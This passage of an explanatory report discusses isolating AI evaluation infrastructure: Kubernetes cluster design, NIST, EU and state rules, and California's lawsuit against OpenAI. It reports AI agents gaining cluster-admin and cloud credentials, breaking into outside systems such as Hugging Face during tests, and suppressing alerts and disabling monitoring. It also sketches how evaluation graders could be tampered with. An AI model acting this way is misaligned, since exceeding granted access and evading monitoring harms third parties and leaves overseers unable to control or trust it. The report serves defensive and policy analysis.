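Two of OpenAI's new tools may also need access to many clusters. Automated testers could do most of their work with the rights of an ordinary research job, which are the rights an attacker would start with. A tool that OpenAI is developing to halt evaluations across the company needs broader rights. If it can only find and stop jobs, someone who steals its credential can interrupt research but can't read secrets or alter results. Giving it cluster-admin for convenience would create the same kind of risk as Hugging Face's connector.

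OpenAI has good reasons not to publish its administrators' names or account details, but it could still say whether the people who train a model can change the environment used to test it. The plan promises clearer rules about who may pause activity or approve its return after an incident, but that promise doesn't cover who can change the clusters day to day.

### When sharing is the better choice

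Besides saving GPUs, a shared cluster leaves staff fewer systems to maintain. If each cluster has a control plane and six important controllers, four clusters have 28 components to update, compared with seven for a single cluster. After the series of flaws in Kyverno in 2026, a company running it on four clusters had to install each fix four times. Old versions are likely to remain on small clusters that nobody looks after.

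A missed update exposes all four teams on a shared cluster, but only one team if each has its own. Separate clusters need more updates, though, so if the staff miss the same share in both cases, the average number of exposed teams is the same. For ordinary research, the company may reasonably prefer the shared cluster, since it is cheaper and its staff know it better. For evaluation, the main concern is that one lapse could expose both the model and its grader, and separation makes that much less likely.

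A shared cluster also makes it easier to keep policy uniform. An administrator can require every team's pods to meet the same standard and see at once where they don't. Separate clusters tend to end up with different policies as each team makes exceptions. A central team can prevent this by applying policies to every cluster automatically, but the program that applies them can then change every cluster. An organisation can't have both fully central control and fully separate administrators. For an evaluation cluster, a reasonable compromise is for the central team to publish updates and the evaluation team to review and install them, with a deadline for urgent fixes.

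The case for separate administrators is strongest for components that check other people's work, such as the graders and task files for release decisions, the logs of those tests, and the software that monitors models for dangerous behaviour. These components are small compared with a training run, and their value depends on preventing people under pressure to release the model from changing them. The people who run these components also don't need cluster-admin on the training clusters.

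Tests in which a model attacks software also need separation because the model may behave like an intruder. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had trouble with such tests. Delinea notes that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

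| Workload | Suitable design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks, data preparation and small experiments | Namespaces in a shared cluster | Colleagues have some trust in each other, and demand varies a lot |
| Teams that need their own controllers or object types | Virtual clusters, with pod rules in the host cluster | Teams can make cluster-wide changes without affecting others |
| Large training runs | A shared cluster with dedicated nodes | One run may need most of the GPUs |
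| Serving customers | Dedicated nodes in a shared cluster if GPUs move between serving and training; otherwise a separate cluster | Moving GPUs saves money, but separation protects customers' data |
| Everyday tests during development | Namespaces in a shared cluster | Speed matters, and few people gain from a false result |
| Tests that decide a release, with their graders and logs | A separate cluster, cloud account and administrators | No single person should control both the model and the evidence about it |
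| Tests in which a model attacks software | A separate cluster with virtual-machine sandboxes and no shared package service | The program under test may try to escape |

An organisation doesn't have to make all these choices at the start. The Kubernetes documentation recommends giving each workload its own namespace, with a name that is unique across all clusters, because the workload is then easier to move to a dedicated cluster later. A company that expects outsiders to rely on its safety tests should plan that move early, before its graders depend on passwords, storage and packages from the training cluster.

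## What laws, standards and developers' commitments require

The main American and European rules on advanced AI don't require a developer to give its evaluation cluster separate administrators. They protect a model's weights from theft more than they protect the graders, settings and logs that produce evidence about the model. Technical standards come closer to the limits that earlier sections recommend, but they are mostly voluntary for private companies.

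### NIST's catalogue of controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53r5*, which federal agencies must apply and other organisations may use voluntarily. It turns two of the older principles, separation of duties and least privilege, into controls AC-5 and AC-6.

AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set permissions to match. NIST explains that the staff who manage access control should "not also administer audit functions". In the example cluster, this would keep the access services away from the outside log. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which duties to separate, so the control would protect graders too only if the organisation lists training a model and grading it as duties to separate.

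AC-6, least privilege, limits people, and programs acting for them, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". One of its ten optional additions calls for regular reviews of whether people still need their rights, which should catch a cluster-admin binding left over from a night-time repair. Another, AC-6(8), addresses the confused-deputy problem by preventing software the organization chooses from running with more rights than the person using it.

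However, the "moderate baseline", the set of 287 controls that NIST selects for systems of medium sensitivity, includes AC-5 but not AC-6(8). An agency can therefore apply the whole baseline without checking whether tenants can use its controllers' rights.

### Overlays for supercomputers and AI

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. The final overlay for high-performance computing (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adds guidance to 60 controls and covers systems that train AI models. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), divides a system into zones for access, management, computing and storage. Under the draft, only administrators may enter the management zone, by a route that ordinary users don't share, and administrators with root access should use a separate, ordinary account for their own jobs.

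This is good advice for a Slurm cluster, but it only separates users from administrators and doesn't keep one team's administrators out of another team's work. The draft adds nothing to AC-5, and it notes that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. It also makes the computing zone one of the lowest priorities for detailed logging, because parallel jobs can produce enormous logs. This poorly suits tests of AI agents, because their code runs in that zone.

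NIST is also writing overlays for AI, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project covers training and test data, model weights and configuration settings, so it could eventually protect evaluation components as well as models.

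In a January outline, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent a unique identity, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. An organisation that followed this advice would not have had a credential like Hugging Face's connector key or OpenAI's shared package login. But the outline is for organisations that use predictive models, for instance to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST has yet to publish a volume for AI developers, and plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

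### Kubernetes advice that companies could ignore

Two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, have published more specific advice. NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2022) recommends that administrators:

- block pods from the cloud metadata service;
- withhold the API token from pods that don't need it;
- prevent each group of users from viewing or editing other groups' resources;
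- send logs to outside storage where the cluster can add entries but not delete or overwrite them;
- review permissions regularly and whenever the administrators change.

Four years later, agents at both Hugging Face and OpenAI got cloud credentials from the metadata service. The advice was public, free and correct, but two capable companies still hadn't fully applied it. Giving somebody the authority to check whether companies follow such advice would probably help more than publishing more of it.

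### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice describes one way to do this. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may comply by other means and that the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

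The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to guard against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Each provider names the attackers it intends to withstand, then chooses measures to match. According to ALLAI (2025), these measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.

The insider measures are the most relevant to cluster administrators. The code calls for background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights, or who could reasonably obtain such access, which would normally include anyone with cluster-admin rights on a training cluster. The code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy itself or commit sabotage, and calls for sandboxing it. Signatories should also check training data for signs of tampering.

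The code calls for valid, reproducible evaluation results. This concerns the quality of the test and doesn't limit who can alter it, so a provider could design an excellent grader and still let the training team's administrator edit it. A strict regulator might argue that a result is not valid if someone could have changed it unnoticed, but the code doesn't state this.

Under a framework published by METR (2025), a provider doesn't have to apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for tampering, because a customer can be misled about a weaker model too.

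### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US law on developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

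These words cover more than theft. "Modification" includes planting a backdoor in a checkpoint, and "internal" parties include administrators. But the law only requires developers to describe their measures and doesn't set a standard those measures must meet. A developer that wrote that it trusts its administrators with cluster-admin rights would be addressing the requirement but describing weak protection.

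The developer writes the framework, so it has some control over what counts as a breach. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports one such disagreement, over whether OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 protects test results only indirectly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knowingly published a falsified safety test could break the law. The company's framework must also address the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. But if an administrator changes nine test records, as in the earlier example, and the company finds out before publishing anything, it may not have to report the tampering. The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring and a change to the weights that leads to death or injury, but not a person altering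 a grader.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which has no such requirement.

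An Illinois law signed in July 2026 may come closest to providing an outside check. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to a cluster could list every binding and search for escalation paths instead of relying on the company's description. But if the administrators under review could have edited the logs, the auditor can establish who has power over the evaluations now but not whether anyone has misused it.

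### RAND's security levels and developers' promises

Developers often describe their security using terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The report defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop from stealing the weights |
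|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Security level 3 (SL3) is the lowest level that covers insider threats, so a developer at SL2 does not claim to withstand attacks by its own administrators. A framework hosted by METR sets SL3 as the minimum and calls for limits on unmonitored internal access to model weights.

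The three leading American developers have made different promises:

- **Google DeepMind:** The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- **OpenAI:** In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it said that it used Kubernetes roles to enforce least privilege and admission policies to restrict workloads. Access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person.
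- **Anthropic:** Besides the two-party authorisation mentioned earlier, its safeguards of May 2025 limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. But its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this security standard had to stop. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

All three companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ. Anthropic's exclusion was candid, and few organisations can reliably stop a determined administrator, but it left out the people this kind of access control is supposed to restrain. OpenAI had described least privilege, admission policies and approvals by several people two years before agents gained cluster-admin rights on one of its research clusters, so a company's commitment to a type of control is weak evidence that every binding follows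 it.

Measures against theft can also be useless against tampering. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If data can leave the cluster at only one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. Someone who changes nine test results edits only a few kilobytes and sends nothing out of the cluster, so the limit doesn't slow them down.

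### Weights, graders and logs

The table compares how directly the main texts protect a model and the evidence about it.

| Text | Force | Weights | Graders and test settings | Logs and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Binding on federal agencies | As part of the system | If the organisation lists them | Yes, with separate staff |
| NIST's AI overlays | Advice, unfinished | Yes | Test data and configuration settings | Separate identities for monitoring agents |
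| NSA and CISA's guidance | Advice | Not by name | Not by name | Yes, in outside storage |
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Yes | Quality of tests only | Monitoring of access to weights |
| SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Yes, including changes | Only through the ban on misleading statements | Only where a model evades oversight |

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to protect test data from unauthorised access. That would help keep answers out of training data, but a developer could protect the answers and still leave the grader open to changes.

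The emphasis on weights is reasonable because a company can't take back a stolen model, but it can repeat a corrupted test if it finds out in time. However, these laws rely heavily on developers' own tests to decide which models need stronger safeguards, so a false result can also weaken the protection of the weights.

Legislators could fix much of this with a small change to SB 53, so that its phrase about unauthorised modification covers "the tasks, graders, settings and logs of any evaluation that the framework relies on" as well as the weights. Developers would then have to explain who can change these. The change wouldn't force any developer to buy a second cluster or affect small teams' everyday tests.

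### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The July 2026 intrusions have led to a lawsuit under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance.

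Bonta's office calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It adds that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

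The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that one of the state's allegations cites OpenAI's disclosure, in early October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If one identity can both act and disable the monitoring of its actions, the company has broken the second rule of separation of duties given earlier.

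OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general.

The response is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, but it doesn't address the claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI itself says that agents gained administrative rights, so the two sides are unlikely to argue much about that. The state's best evidence may be that OpenAI's responders let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. To prove deception, the state will also have to show that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, which is a separate question from whether the safeguards were good enough.

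California wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. It also wants an order to change the company's practices, which would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could matter more than the fines, because it could give OpenAI a specific legal duty where SB 53 lets the company define its own. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.
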